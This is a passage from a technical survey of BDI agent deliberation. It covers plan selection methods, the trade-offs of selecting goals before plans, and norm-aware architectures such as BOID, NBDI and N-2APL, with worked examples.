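When the agent reaches the transport goal, it looks for plans that are both relevant (the trigger matches) and applicable (the agent believes the condition). Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, use conditions like these:

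```
+!transport : flies(Airline, From, To)       <- fly.
+!transport : station(From) & station(To)    <- take_train.
```

If two airlines fly the route, the first rule is applicable in two ways, one for each airline. Each way is a plan instance, so the agent has three instances to choose from.

An AgentSpeak programmer can write a function to select the plan, whereas JACK and GOAL use the order of the rules in the code, so with these rules the agent would fly whenever it could. If the chosen plan fails, a BDI agent generally tries another applicable one, and if none are left, it looks one level up.

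The plans that the agent passed over are therefore its back-ups, and programmers often remove them by accident. Suppose the train is better for journeys under 500 km. The order of the rules can't express this, so a programmer may add "distance over 500 km" to the condition for flying. That condition was meant to test only whether flying is possible, but now it also tests whether flying is a good idea. As a result, if the train is full on a short journey, the agent has no other plan, even when there are seats on a plane.

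### Scoring plans in the current situation

Padgham and Singh leave the conditions alone and give each plan a score. The programmer writes a default value, a list of formulas with a number for each, and a function that combines the numbers of whichever formulas are true. Their example has these values:

| Plan | Default | Values in particular situations |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5 | 2 if the airline's rating is below 2; 7 if it is above 4; −10 if there is a volcanic ash warning |
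| Train | 3 | 8 if the journey is under 500 km |

For a 400 km journey with a five-star airline, flying scores 7 and the train scores 8. The agent tries the train first and keeps the flight as a back-up. At 800 km the train scores only 3, so the agent flies.

If there is also an ash warning, two of the formulas for flying are true, and the result depends on how the agent combines them. Padgham and Singh define two main functions, where V(φ) is the number attached to formula φ:

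ESum = the sum of V(φ) over every true φ that no other true formula implies

EMax = the largest V(φ) among the same formulas

The restriction prevents double counting. A direct flight has no stops and also fewer than two stops, but only the more specific formula counts. With ESum, the flight scores 7 − 10 = −3, and the agent takes the train. With EMax, it scores 7, so on a long journey the agent flies despite the ash. EMax suits formulas that measure overlapping things, such as an airline's overall rating and the quality of its food, but a programmer who used it here would make a dangerous mistake.

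The programmer also has to keep the numbers comparable across plans. Padgham and Singh think this is manageable because a goal seldom has more than five types of plan. The formulas make it easy to explain a choice to non-programmers. Padgham and Singh built the method as a library for Jadex but report no experiment with it.

In *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers use conditional preferences instead of numbers. For example, an agent may prefer to drive to a nearby place and fly to a distant one, other things being equal. The researchers convert these preferences into prioritised rules before the agent runs, so it can still react to events as usual.

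The conversion is difficult when a preference depends on a choice that comes later. Someone may prefer not to travel unless they can pay online, but the agent decides whether to travel before it decides how to pay. The method therefore records which subgoals will certainly follow from each plan and which might. In a later version, described in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022), the agent uses its belief base's inference engine to reason about preferences.

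### Softgoals

Plans also have side effects, and people disagree about how much these matter. Nunes and Luck (2014), in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, represent such concerns as softgoals. A softgoal is a broad objective, such as saving money, that a plan satisfies to a greater or lesser degree. The designer lists how much each plan might contribute to each softgoal, from 0 to 1, with a probability for each possibility. The expected contribution of plan p to softgoal s is

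EC(p, s) = Σ probability × contribution

The user gives each softgoal a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The utility of the plan is then

PU(p) = Σ weight(s) × EC(p, s), summed over all softgoals

and the agent chooses the plan with the highest utility. The time this takes grows linearly.

Nunes and Luck tested the method on an agent that commutes by bicycle, bus, car or motorcycle. The softgoals were safety from crashes, security from robbery, speed, low cost and comfort. With equal weights, the car had the highest utility, at 0.63, just ahead of the bus at 0.62. If the user cared only about safety and cost, and weighted them equally, the bicycle scored 0.90 and the car 0.47.

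In 5,000 runs with random weights, the agent's average satisfaction was 0.66. Choosing at random gave 0.60, and always taking the car gave 0.64. The agent itself took the car 2,903 times. Its advantage over always driving was statistically significant but small. The simulation also drew its outcomes from the same probabilities that the agent used, so it doesn't show what happens when a designer's estimates are wrong. They may well be wrong, since few designers will know how likely each outcome is. (The test gives a car a 15 per cent chance of crashing on every trip.)

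A plan with subgoals can inherit its contributions from the plans below it. Nunes and Luck take the average over the plans for each subgoal, because they don't know in advance which one will score best under the user's weights. The average can mislead the agent. In the holiday tree, the two flights cost $120 on average and the train costs $115. If contributions to saving money are proportional to price, an agent that cares only about money will take the train and miss the $90 flight.

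### Passing information up the tree

Visser and colleagues keep the alternatives separate instead of averaging them. The programmer labels the plans at the bottom of the tree with their cost and with properties such as hotel quality. Before the agent runs, an automatic procedure passes this information up the tree. Each plan's summary combines the properties of all its subgoals, and each goal's summary lists the possible values from all its plans. For example, the summary for accommodation lists basic, three-star and five-star as the possible qualities. If a property may end up with no value, the summary includes "null". The possible values for the airline include "null" because the agent might take the train.

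In the summary for the whole holiday, the cost ranges from $190 to $1,055. The lower figure is the cost of the backpacker hostel and the Jetstar flight. The upper figure is the cost of all six bookings, which the agent would pay if it tried every one and got no refund when a booking failed.

Users state their preferences in terms of these summaries and don't need to know what plans exist. Someone might ask for five-star accommodation, or for Jetstar if the accommodation is five-star. These are preferences, not goals, so the user still gets a holiday if Jetstar is full. When the agent chooses between the hostel and hotel plans, it can tell that only the hotel plan could lead to five stars, even though it hasn't chosen a hotel yet. It can also use preferences to order subgoals. If the user wants to go by train and spend the savings on a better room, the agent should book the train first.

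Visser and colleagues implemented the method in Jadex and demonstrated it with case studies of the holiday program. Unlike GROVE, the method does not compare complete executions in advance. The drawback is that each summary lists the possible values of each property separately, so it shows that five-star hotels and Qantas flights are both possible, but not that together they cost $550.

### Looking ahead

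Suppose a client has $450 and the agent books the five-star hotel first. That leaves $50, which isn't enough for any of the transport. An agent could avoid this by simulating the combinations before booking anything.

Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006), in *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages*, do this in the language CANPLAN with hierarchical task network planning, which uses stored methods to break a task into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. Plan-rules are much like these methods, so the planner can search the agent's own plan library. The programmer decides where in the tree the agent should look ahead, and elsewhere the agent chooses plans as usual. If the programmer asks for lookahead at the holiday goal, the agent rejects the five-star hotel and picks one of the six combinations that the client can afford.

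Sardina and Padgham, in *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning*, argue that lookahead is often desirable and sometimes essential to guarantee that the agent can achieve its goal. But looking ahead can take a long time. The holiday tree has nine combinations, while a plan with ten subgoals and three plans for each has 59,049. While the agent compares them, someone else may book the last seat, so it makes sense to look ahead only where a bad choice would be hard to undo.

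### Planning from first principles

Lookahead through a plan library can't find a plan that nobody wrote. If there are no trains or flights, the holiday agent won't find the option of taking a bus to another city and a train from there. A first-principles planner could find this route. It starts from a description of the current state, the goal state and the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

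An agent can use such a planner when no stored plan is applicable, or to make the condition of a stored plan true. De Silva, Padgham and Sardina, in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems*, argue that the new plans should reuse the designer's knowledge where possible, instead of consisting only of low-level actions. For example, a designer may have had good reasons for the way a stored plan books a hotel, and a planner that works only with low-level actions cannot take those reasons into account.

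### GePetto

Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, dispense with the plan library. They argue that BDI languages relied on stored plans because early planners were too slow, and that planners have since improved enough to replace them. Their architecture, GePetto, needs a description of the available actions and a set of desires, each with a condition that determines when it is relevant. In a factory, for example, when a block arrives on the feed belt, the agent gains the desire to have certain machines process it.

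GePetto gets from desires to actions in three stages:

1. The **desire filter** keeps the desires whose condition holds and which are not already satisfied. It then removes those that the agent cannot achieve. It could run a planner on every desire to find out, but Meneguzzi and colleagues recommend a quicker estimate that rules out only desires that are certainly impossible.
2. The **intention filter** looks for a set of the remaining desires that a single generalised plan can achieve. These desires become intentions.
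3. The agent picks an intention, works out a sequence of actions for it from the generalised plan, and starts to carry them out.

A generalised plan is a short program with loops and conditional jumps that solves a family of similar problems. For packing twenty parcels, it can give the steps for one parcel and repeat them, whereas an ordinary plan lists every movement for every parcel. Turning the program into a particular sequence of actions takes little computation, so GePetto does this at the last moment. If an action fails, GePetto tries to produce a new sequence from the current state, and it drops the intention only when the program no longer yields one.

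The agent runs the two filters again only when it has no intentions left, so a new desire has to wait, however urgent it is. The intention filter could also have to consider millions of sets, since 25 desires have more than 33 million non-empty subsets, and the published algorithm does not specify which to try first.

Meneguzzi and colleagues compared GePetto with an agent that had the same desires and action descriptions but used a classical planner to make a separate plan for each desire. They ran both on one core of an Apple M1 Max processor.

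In the first test, each agent packed parcels in a warehouse with 15 locations. The number of boxes and packages rose from 10 to 50 and the number of desires from 5 to 25. Actions never failed, and each planner had a limit of five minutes. GePetto called its planner once regardless of the number of desires, while the other agent called its planner once per desire, up to 25 times. GePetto also spent substantially less time reasoning in total.

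In the second, harder test, a factory cell with ten machines received between 10 and 50 blocks, each of which needed three machines chosen at random. At every step there was a 20 per cent chance that a machine would break down for six steps, though only one could be broken at a time. Generating a generalised plan from scratch now took orders of magnitude longer than generating classical plans one by one.

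The researchers therefore ran the generalised planner beforehand to produce a sketch, a partly completed plan, and let GePetto repair it during the test. With the sketch, GePetto again made fewer calls and needed much less time than the classical agent. It also accumulated fewer unfinished intentions when machines broke down.

The warehouse result is good evidence that one generalised plan can replace many ordinary ones when the tasks are alike and nothing goes wrong. The factory result is weaker evidence, because the classical agent had no sketch or other preparation. Meneguzzi and colleagues also wrote the classical planner, so a faster one might narrow the gap in time. Neither test included an agent with a plan library, which the design is meant to replace. A household robot might gain less from generalised plans than a warehouse robot would, because fetching medicine, charging and tidying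 have little in common.

### Advancing several plans at once

An agent with several intentions also has to choose which plan to advance next. A good plan for each goal isn't enough if the plans interfere with one another. Yao and Logan, in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover with two plans of two steps each:

- To test a rock, it collects a sample, which it can do only at its present location, and then analyses the sample, which overwrites the image in its memory.
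- To send the image, it compresses the image in its memory and then transmits it, which requires it to move.

If the rover finishes either plan before starting the other, the second plan becomes impossible. To complete both, it has to collect the sample and compress the image before doing anything else. Methods that switch only between whole plans cannot find this order.

Yao and Logan's algorithm, SA, searches for such orders with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses random simulations to decide which branches are worth exploring. Each branch is a possible order of steps from the agent's goal-plan trees. SA repeats the following steps:

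1. Starting from the current state, follow the most promising branch to its end, with some allowance for branches it has seldom visited.
2. Add the steps that the agent could take next.
3. Pick one of these and simulate the rest at random several times, until the agent has achieved all its goals or is stuck.
4. Record the best result along the whole branch.

The agent then takes whichever first step led to the most achieved goals in the simulations. If two steps tie, it takes the one that makes the goals' completion times more even. The simulations cover both the choice of plan for each subgoal and the order of steps, so SA selects plans and intentions together.

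In their tests, SA ran 100 rounds of search with 10 simulations in each. The agents had ten goals, with randomly generated trees whose steps could undo one another's conditions. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of ten:

| Method | Stable world, two plans per goal | Stable world, 75% chance that a goal has only one plan | Changing world, two plans per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
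| Finish one intention before starting the next | 10 | 7.36 | 3.28 |
| Round robin | 2.82 | 2.12 | 1 |
| Delay subgoals that would cause a clash | 9.72 | 8.52 | Not tested |
| Put the intention most likely to become blocked first | Not tested | Not tested | 8.56 |
| SA | 10 | 10 | 9.08 |

Round robin did badly because it kept switching between plans that depended on the same facts. Clashes were common because all ten trees used the same 20 facts. They may be rarer in a program whose author has tried to avoid them. Yao and Logan also tested a more realistic problem, in which a lift in a ten-storey building received ten requests at once. SA met all ten requests, but so did two other methods, finishing one intention at a time and delaying subgoals. SA's advantage was that it spread the waiting more evenly, though only slightly more evenly than delaying subgoals did.

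Steps in different plans can also help one another. *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions* (Yao et al., 2016) presents a scheduler that looks for actions in one intention that restore a condition another needs. In a preliminary evaluation, it did better than the failure handling in existing BDI languages. These methods are hard to rank, however. *Progressing Intention Progression* (Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith) describes research on goal-plan trees as fragmented and proposes a contest to compare approaches.

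### What each method costs

A designer who replaces stored plans with a planner must instead describe every action accurately, and an error in one description can spoil any plan that includes that action.

| Method | Time | What the designer or user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule order | Almost none beyond checking conditions | An order for the rules |
| Situational scores | A check of each formula for each plan instance | Formulas, comparable numbers and a way to combine them |
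| Softgoals | Grows linearly | Contributions with probabilities, and a weight for each softgoal |
| Summaries | Computed largely before the agent runs | Costs and properties of the lowest plans, and the user's preferences |
| Lookahead in a plan library | Can grow exponentially with the number of subgoals | Plan-rules, effects of actions, and the points at which to look ahead |
| Classical planning | One search per desire | Preconditions and effects of every action, and goals described as states |
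| GePetto | One search for many similar desires, but a very slow one in complex settings | The same as classical planning, and sometimes a sketch |
| SA | 1,000 simulations per search in the tests; the agent can reuse the result until its goals or the world change | Plan-rules, and preconditions and effects of every action |

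## What is lost when goals are chosen before plans?

Most plan selection methods start only after the agent has adopted a goal, so the time and other resources a plan needs cannot influence which goal the agent chooses.

Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, gives the example of someone planning a holiday with a list of places to visit. As they work through the details, they find that the travel costs too much and takes up too much of the trip, so they cut some places. In a standard AI planning problem, the places would be fixed goals, and the planner could not drop any of them as not worth the trouble. Thomason argues that an agent may be unable to tell which desires to give up unless goal selection is part of planning.

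### Two cases with the household robot

To measure the loss, it helps to borrow a formula from partial satisfaction planning, a branch of AI planning in which the planner may leave some goals unachieved:

net benefit = total worth of the goals achieved − total cost of the actions

Suppose guests are about to arrive and the household robot has time for only one job. It can fetch flowers that a florist left at the front gate, or it can tidy the living room. The numbers in this example are invented.

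| Goal | Worth | Cost of cheapest plan | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the flowers | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Tidy the living room | 8 | 2 | 6 |

A robot that selects its goal by worth fetches the flowers, for a net value of 3, but if it chose the goal and plan together, it would tidy the room, for a net value of 6. Improving only its plan selection would not help, because it already uses the best plan for fetching the flowers.

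The loss is the difference in cost (5) minus the difference in worth (2), so it can never exceed the difference in cost, and it is small when the plans cost about the same. Choosing the goal first also loses nothing when one goal is far more important. If delivering medicine were worth 100 and no plan cost more than 10, the robot could choose the medicine over either of these jobs without looking at any plans.

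Choosing the goal first can also leave the robot worse off than doing nothing. If fetching the flowers cost 12, a robot already committed to fetching them would end up with −2, while a robot that compares goals and plans together could do nothing and end up with 0.

A simple remedy for the first case is to give the goal selector an estimate of the lowest plan cost for each goal, which an agent could get from cost summaries like those of Visser and colleagues. This does not work in the second case, where the goals are compatible but their plans overlap.

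Suppose there are no guests, and the robot has time to fetch both the flowers and the post, which are at the same gate. The trip takes 4 units of effort, carrying the flowers adds 3, and emptying the post box adds 1.

| Goals | Worth | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers only | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Post only | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Both, in separate trips | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Both, in one trip | 14 | 8 | 6 |

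A robot that judges each goal alone drops the post, because fetching it would take more effort than it is worth. It fetches only the flowers and nets 3, when fetching both in one trip would have netted 6. The robot estimated the effort correctly, but it mistakenly counted the effort of the trip against the post when it was going to make that trip anyway.

The robot could instead calculate how much each further goal would add to the cost of those it has already accepted. The post would then add only 1, so the robot would accept it. But this works only because the flowers are worth fetching on their own. If they were worth 6, each goal alone would net −1, and a robot that considered goals one at a time would accept neither, even though fetching both would net 2.

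The best plan for a goal can also depend on the other goals. If the robot could cut flowers in the garden for 6, that would be the best plan for flowers alone, with a net benefit of 4. The trip to the gate would still be better overall, because it also brings in the post.

So far, the worth of two goals has been the sum of their separate worths. *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, by Do, Benton and colleagues, points out that this is often wrong in real problems. The post, for example, may be worth much more to the owner if the robot also brings her reading glasses. The paper represents these dependencies by giving values to groups of related goals as well as to single ones. If the post is worth 4, the glasses are worth 3 and having both adds 5, the pair is worth 12. A goal selector with these values can handle such dependencies without looking at plans, but it still won't discover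 that two goals can share a trip.

### What the separation saves

Suppose the robot has ten candidate goals and three plans for each. It can ignore each goal or adopt it with one of the three plans, which gives four options per goal and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations if it chooses goals and plans together. If it selects goals first, it considers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of goals and then at most 30 plans, about a thousandth as many options. With twenty goals, choosing together involves more than a trillion combinations, while choosing goals first involves about a million.

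These figures assume that the robot examines every combination, which neither kind of agent has to do. Easy Deliberation compares goals only in pairs, and ten goals make 45 pairs. A joint choice is also easy if the goals are independent, because the robot can check the 30 plans and keep every goal whose lowest-cost plan costs less than the goal is worth. The million combinations matter when goals compete or share costs, which is also when choosing goals first can go wrong.

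Researchers in partial satisfaction planning have looked for ways to search these combinations without examining them all. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel et al., 2004) compares three planners that maximise net benefit. One uses integer programming, a standard mathematical method for optimising over whole-number choices. The other two use heuristics, or quick estimates, to guide their search. The heuristic planners found plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computation.

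This is good evidence that an agent can consider costs without enumerating every option, but it doesn't show that a BDI agent could do so on every cycle. An agent that is already acting also has to account for planning time, since the flowers may wilt while it compares trips.

### When a plan removes the reason for the goal

In the robot's two cases, the plan affected how much the agent gained. A plan can also make its own goal pointless. Suppose an agent wants to go to the beach to recover from the strain of its job, but the only way it can get there is by quitting the job. In BOID's notation, the desire is

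```
desire    job  ->  beach
```

The agent has a job, so it is right to generate the goal, and the planner correctly finds a plan that gets it to the beach. But once the agent has quit, it has no job to recover from and so no reason to go.

An agent can prevent this by working out the consequences of a goal before committing to it. Thomason's logic, which BOID extends, allows this. In one example, a hiker expects to get wet in the rain and would like to change into dry clothes, but that means going home, which adds two hours of walking the hiker would rather avoid. The logic produces one extension in which the hiker gets dry and walks further, and another in which the hiker stays wet and avoids the walk. The choice between them depends on the agent's preferences.

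BOID's feedback loops serve a similar purpose by feeding each new conclusion back into the rules. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, an obligation to go and help one's neighbours may create a second obligation to tell them one is coming.

These loops can take account of a plan only if someone has written its consequences as belief rules. The hiker's walk home, for example, is a step in a plan, but it appears in the logic as a belief about what changing clothes involves. Thomason calls a similar rule in another example a "fairly crude" substitute for working out the step by planning. Such a rule also allows for only one way to achieve the goal, so it can't represent the choice between flowers from the gate and flowers from the garden.

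For the beach, a belief rule doesn't work even though there is only one plan. Suppose the designer adds this rule:

```
belief    beach  ->  not job
```

The extension already contains "job", so the desire rule adds "beach". The new belief rule then cannot apply, because the extension contains the opposite of its conclusion. The result is {job, beach}, as if the agent could go to the beach and keep its job.

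This happens because these rules don't distinguish the present from the future. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) describe a milder version of this problem in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*. An agent believes that a fence is white and desires it to be green. The belief is about now and the desire is about later, so they don't conflict, even though they seem to, and the agent can paint the fence. Broersen and his colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis.

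### Feedback from plans to goals

A more general repair is to send information from the planner back to goal generation. The 2005 paper divides an agent into a component that generates goals and another that generates plans. In the simplest arrangement, information flows only one way:

actions = plan(goals(observations))

Broersen and colleagues warn that this sequence "may or may not be possible" for a given problem or agent, and therefore allow other arrangements.

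With feedback, the beach agent could proceed as follows:

1. It generates the goal of going to the beach.
2. The planner finds that the only plan involves quitting the job.
3. The agent generates its goals again, this time assuming that it has no job. The desire rule no longer applies, so the goal disappears.

However, the agent then has no reason to quit its job, so it keeps it, and the desire for the beach returns. Unless the agent records that it has already rejected this goal with this plan, it can repeat the same reasoning indefinitely.

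The 2001 version of BOID avoids loops because its feedback is simpler. When the planner fails, the agent moves down its ranked list of extensions until it finds one it can carry out or reaches the end of the list.

This feedback rules out impossible goals but not expensive or self-defeating ones. Quitting the job is feasible, so the planner would have no reason to reject the extension. In the robot's first case, it would likewise accept the flowers, because a plan exists, even though it costs 7. To catch these goals, the planner would have to return what each plan costs and what else it changes, and the agent would have to compare several extensions before choosing one. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching losses and gains to the rules, but leave this, and the relation between selecting extensions and planning, to further research.

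van Riemsdijk and Dastani, in *Plan Generation and Plan Execution in Agent Programming*, develop another idea from BOID, which is to build extensions out of plans. Suppose a PRS-style agent, which picks a plan for each subgoal only on reaching it, has a plan to take the bus into town, get a birthday cake and eat it. Until it has decided how to get the cake, it can't easily tell whether this plan will clash with its other plans, for instance by using money that another one needs.

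Their alternative is to fill in the plans before executing them. The agent repeatedly replaces a subgoal with the stored plan for it and adds the result to its set of plans only if it is compatible with the plans already there. The agent can then execute the plans that consist entirely of basic actions. Each of these plans provably has the same effect as some plan that a usual agent could start with and fill in during execution. Planning ahead therefore gives the agent no new abilities, but it prevents the agent from combining plans that clash.

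An agent that fills in every step in advance loses some of the flexibility of partial plans and may find, for example, that the cake shop has closed. The outcome also depends on the order in which the agent adds its plans, because an early one can block several later ones. Since the method only tests whether plans are compatible, it would allow the robot to make two separate trips to the gate when one would do.

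### Programming the order of the stages

Dastani and van der Torre leave the order of the stages to the programmer. In their BOID-plan language, each stage is a separate instruction, and the programmer can combine the instructions in various ways. One agent could use the usual order, and another could generate plans for several sets of goals before selecting any of them. In outline (this is not the language's own notation), the two programs might be:

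```
Goals first                     Plans before the final choice

generate sets of goals          generate sets of goals
select a set                    generate plans for each set
generate plans for it           select a set, with its plans
execute the plans               execute the plans
```

If its selection instruction compared net benefits, the second program would get the robot's first case right, but not necessarily the second. If the planner made separate plans for the flowers and the post, their combined cost would be 12 and their net benefit only 2, so the robot would still leave the post behind. The planner also has to look for a single plan that achieves the whole set of goals.

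BOID-plan treats goal generation and planning as ways of resolving conflicts. The programmer can derive conflicts between plans from information about resources or specify them directly. One trip that serves two goals is not a conflict, so a procedure that searches only for conflicts would miss it. GePetto comes closer to finding it, because it searches for a set of desires that a single generalised plan can achieve. A Markov decision process avoids the problem by assigning values to actions without first selecting a goal.

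### Explanation and modularity

Besides being faster, choosing goals before plans may give the agent less reason to change its mind. Suppose the robot has chosen its goal and plan together and has started tidying. If a neighbour then carries the flowers from the gate to the porch, the cost of fetching them falls from 7 to 3 and their net benefit rises to 7, so the robot has a reason to switch. A robot that selects goals only by worth can ignore changes in cost until it needs a plan.

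Choosing goals first may also make it easier for the agent to explain itself. The developers of GOAL point out that people explain their actions by citing beliefs and goals, and their language bases its decisions on both. The household robot could say that it went to the gate because its owner wanted flowers. But the robot only needs a record of its goals to say this. A robot that chose the flowers and the post together could give the same explanation, and could add that it fetched the post because it was going there anyway. A robot that had dropped the post could explain clearly that the post wasn't worth a trip, but that would be a poor reason.

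The case for modularity is stronger. In the 2005 paper, Broersen and colleagues argue that splitting an agent into components makes the design easier to understand, reuse and maintain. A programmer can change a component's internals without touching the other components, as long as it still gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Broersen and colleagues also prove that certain properties of a component, such as including its input in its output, correspond to simple rules of logic. That property suits beliefs, which should include what the agent has observed, but not desires, since people don't desire everything they believe.

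Feedback between goals and plans makes this kind of analysis harder, because the goals depend on what the planner can do. Replacing the planner with a better one could change which goals the agent adopts, even if the goal component stayed the same. Broersen and colleagues list feedback loops among the main remaining issues in the logical analysis of such designs.

Their theorems establish properties of the components, but don't show whether programmers work faster or make fewer mistakes. Rao and Georgeff's air-combat figures don't show this either, because they compare stored plans with FORTRAN. Researchers have done more to test the speed of goal selection. Pokahr and colleagues showed that an agent can select goals very quickly without considering plans, but they did not measure how much better its choices would have been if it had considered plans too.

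## How do norms enter the deliberation?

A norm may concern what an agent achieves or how it achieves it, so norms can affect the choice of both goals and plans. In BOID, for example, obligations compete with desires while the agent generates its goals.

One general approach is to treat a norm as a goal about the agent's own reasoning, or meta-goal. That its owner has her medicine is an ordinary goal for the household robot. That it puts residents' requests before guests' requests is a meta-goal, because it concerns how the robot selects goals. House rules could act as meta-goals at four points:

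| Point of entry | House rule | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal generation | Offer every guest a drink | A guest's arrival produces the goal of offering a drink |
| Goal selection | Residents' requests come first | The robot adopts the owner's errand and leaves the guest's for later |
| Plan generation | Never carry medicine and food together | The planner builds two trips instead of one |
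| Plan selection | Keep out of the bedrooms at night | The robot picks the route through the hall |

A programmer could get much the same behaviour by writing each norm into the conditions of the robot's plan-rules. But the robot would then have no record of the norms, so it could not learn a new one from somebody else, drop one that no longer applied or decide that breaking one was justified.

### Norms as events

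In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues want an agent to decide, for reasons, whether to obey a norm. They therefore reject the simplest way to add norms, a filter that removes every candidate goal that breaks one, because an agent with such a filter would obey every norm it could. They also deny that a norm should automatically become an intention. For example, an academic department may expect its staff to attend the weekly seminar, but someone who has promised to make a phone call at that time may have good reason to miss it.

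As Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg later did, they distinguish a group's norms from obligations that carry a penalty. Their agent runs a modified version of Rao and Georgeff's loop:

1. When the condition of a norm or obligation becomes true, the agent posts an event to its queue.
2. The event selector picks one or more events.
3. The agent adds potential events, which are duties that would arise only if it made a particular choice.
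4. The option generator returns sets of plans that the agent could adopt together.
5. The agent selects one of these sets, using its ranking of norms and obligations.

The event only prompts the agent to respond. The plan library may contain plans for evading the duty as well as for complying with it. Dignum and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous agent that leaves the country to escape a burdensome obligation.

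In the third step, Al can't do both Bob's task and Chris's. Bob is Al's boss in this version, so the obligation to Bob ranks higher. With no other norms, Al has three options: do Bob's task, do Chris's or do neither. If a norm also requires him to tell anyone whose task he does not intend to do, he has eight options, because he can send or withhold each required message. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris that he won't do the other one.

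Like BOID's complete extensions, potential events let Al consider this duty before he chooses, which matters if he has no way to reach Bob. But the number of options grows quickly with the number of tasks. If Al can do only one of n tasks, he has n·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ options, or 6,144 for ten tasks. The paper works through Al's case but reports no experiment.

A ranking may also leave some choices open. If Chris is under severe personal stress, and a norm protects colleagues in that position, there may be no objective way to rank this norm against the obligation to Bob. Al then chooses according to personal preferences, which Dignum and colleagues regard as part of an agent's personality.

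### Choosing which norms to fulfil

Once a norm has produced a goal, the agent may have to choose between that goal and its own. In *Normative KGP Agents*, Sadri, Stathis and Toni leave this choice to priorities that the programmer writes. In one example, John has £600 and wants a new computer that costs £500, but he has received a £150 parking fine. If his priorities make him socially responsible, he pays the fine and perhaps buys a cheaper hard disk. If they make him irresponsible, he ignores the fine and buys the computer.

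John can also be selective about which norms he follows. He wants to build an extension, which he has to report to the local authority, and to plant a large tree, which would block his neighbour's view. He might report the extension, since this does little harm to his plans, and plant the tree anyway.

Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, in *NBDI*, have the agent calculate which norms to fulfil. Their architecture keeps norms out of the options function, so that the agent forms its desires independently. A new norm selection function then gives each active norm two scores:

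- The **fulfilment score** rises if the norm requires something the agent wants, falls if the norm forbids something the agent wants, and rises with any reward the agent wants.
- The **violation score** reflects how the punishments would affect the agent's desires.

The agent plans to fulfil a norm if the norm's fulfilment score is at least as high as its violation score. If two norms it plans to fulfil conflict, the agent compares the combined scores for fulfilling one and violating the other.

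Neto and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that wants to evacuate aid workers from a dangerous area in bad weather. A commander has issued three norms, with rewards and punishments in the form of troops and aircraft. Each item counts as one point:

| Norm | Fulfil | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evacuate workers who are in danger | +3 | −1 |
| 2. Do not evacuate workers in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
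| 3. Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

The agent gets one point for Norm 1 because it already wants to evacuate the workers, and two for the rewards. Taken separately, all three norms are worth fulfilling, but Norms 1 and 2 contradict each other. Fulfilling Norm 1 and violating Norm 2 scores 3 − 2 = 1, while the reverse scores −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent violates Norm 2.

The norms the agent has chosen to fulfil then affect its other choices. Norm 1 raises the priority of the desire to evacuate, which becomes an intention. Norm 3 lowers the priority of any plan that uses helicopters, so the agent evacuates the workers without them.

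Neto and colleagues implemented the architecture on a platform called Normative Jason and demonstrated it with this case, but they did not compare it with another design. Their scores don't follow from their published algorithm. The table counts having to hand back troops as a loss, but in the algorithm a punishment that requires the agent to do something can never lower the violation score. The agent would still make the same choices in this case, but a fine would not deter an agent that followed the algorithm exactly.

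Keeping norms out of goal generation causes a further problem. In NBDI, a norm can raise or lower the priority of an existing desire but cannot create one. If the agent wanted the troops on offer but had no desire to evacuate anyone, it would decide to fulfil Norm 1 but would have no desire that could become the intention to fulfil it.

### Scheduling around sanctions

NBDI cannot work out whether the agent has time to fulfil a norm. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents a language, N-2APL, that includes time. An organisation outside the agent monitors what happens, issues norms and imposes sanctions. An obligation reaches the agent as an event with a required state, a deadline and a sanction. For example, a referee must return a review by 5 pm on Friday or be put on a blacklist.

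The agent adopts the obligation as a goal, and the priority of this goal depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction. The agent doesn't have to care about the review itself. A prohibition also gets its priority from its sanction, but the agent uses it to check plans rather than adopting it as a goal.

The agent builds its schedule in order of priority, much as an AgentSpeak(RT) agent does, but it also drops any plan that would violate a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan's goal. Plans that need the agent's full attention run one at a time, while others can run in parallel. For example, the agent can eat a sandwich on the train while reviewing a paper.

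Alechina and colleagues use the example of a referee with a family emergency, to which the following figures are an invented addition:

| Task | Priority | Time needed | Due in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | 3 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Review for a major conference | 2 | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Review for a workshop | 1 | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The agent schedules the emergency and then the conference review, which it can finish after seven hours. The workshop review is due earlier, so the agent would have to do it before the conference review, which would then finish after eleven hours, an hour late. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the damage to its reputation.

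Priorities in N-2APL rank goals and sanctions but do not measure how much they matter, so the agent would miss any number of workshop reviews to complete one conference review. This ranking is crude, but it lets the agent compute an acceptable schedule in time that grows with the square of the number of plans. As in AgentSpeak(RT), that schedule may not be the best one. Alechina and colleagues show that finding the best schedule is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

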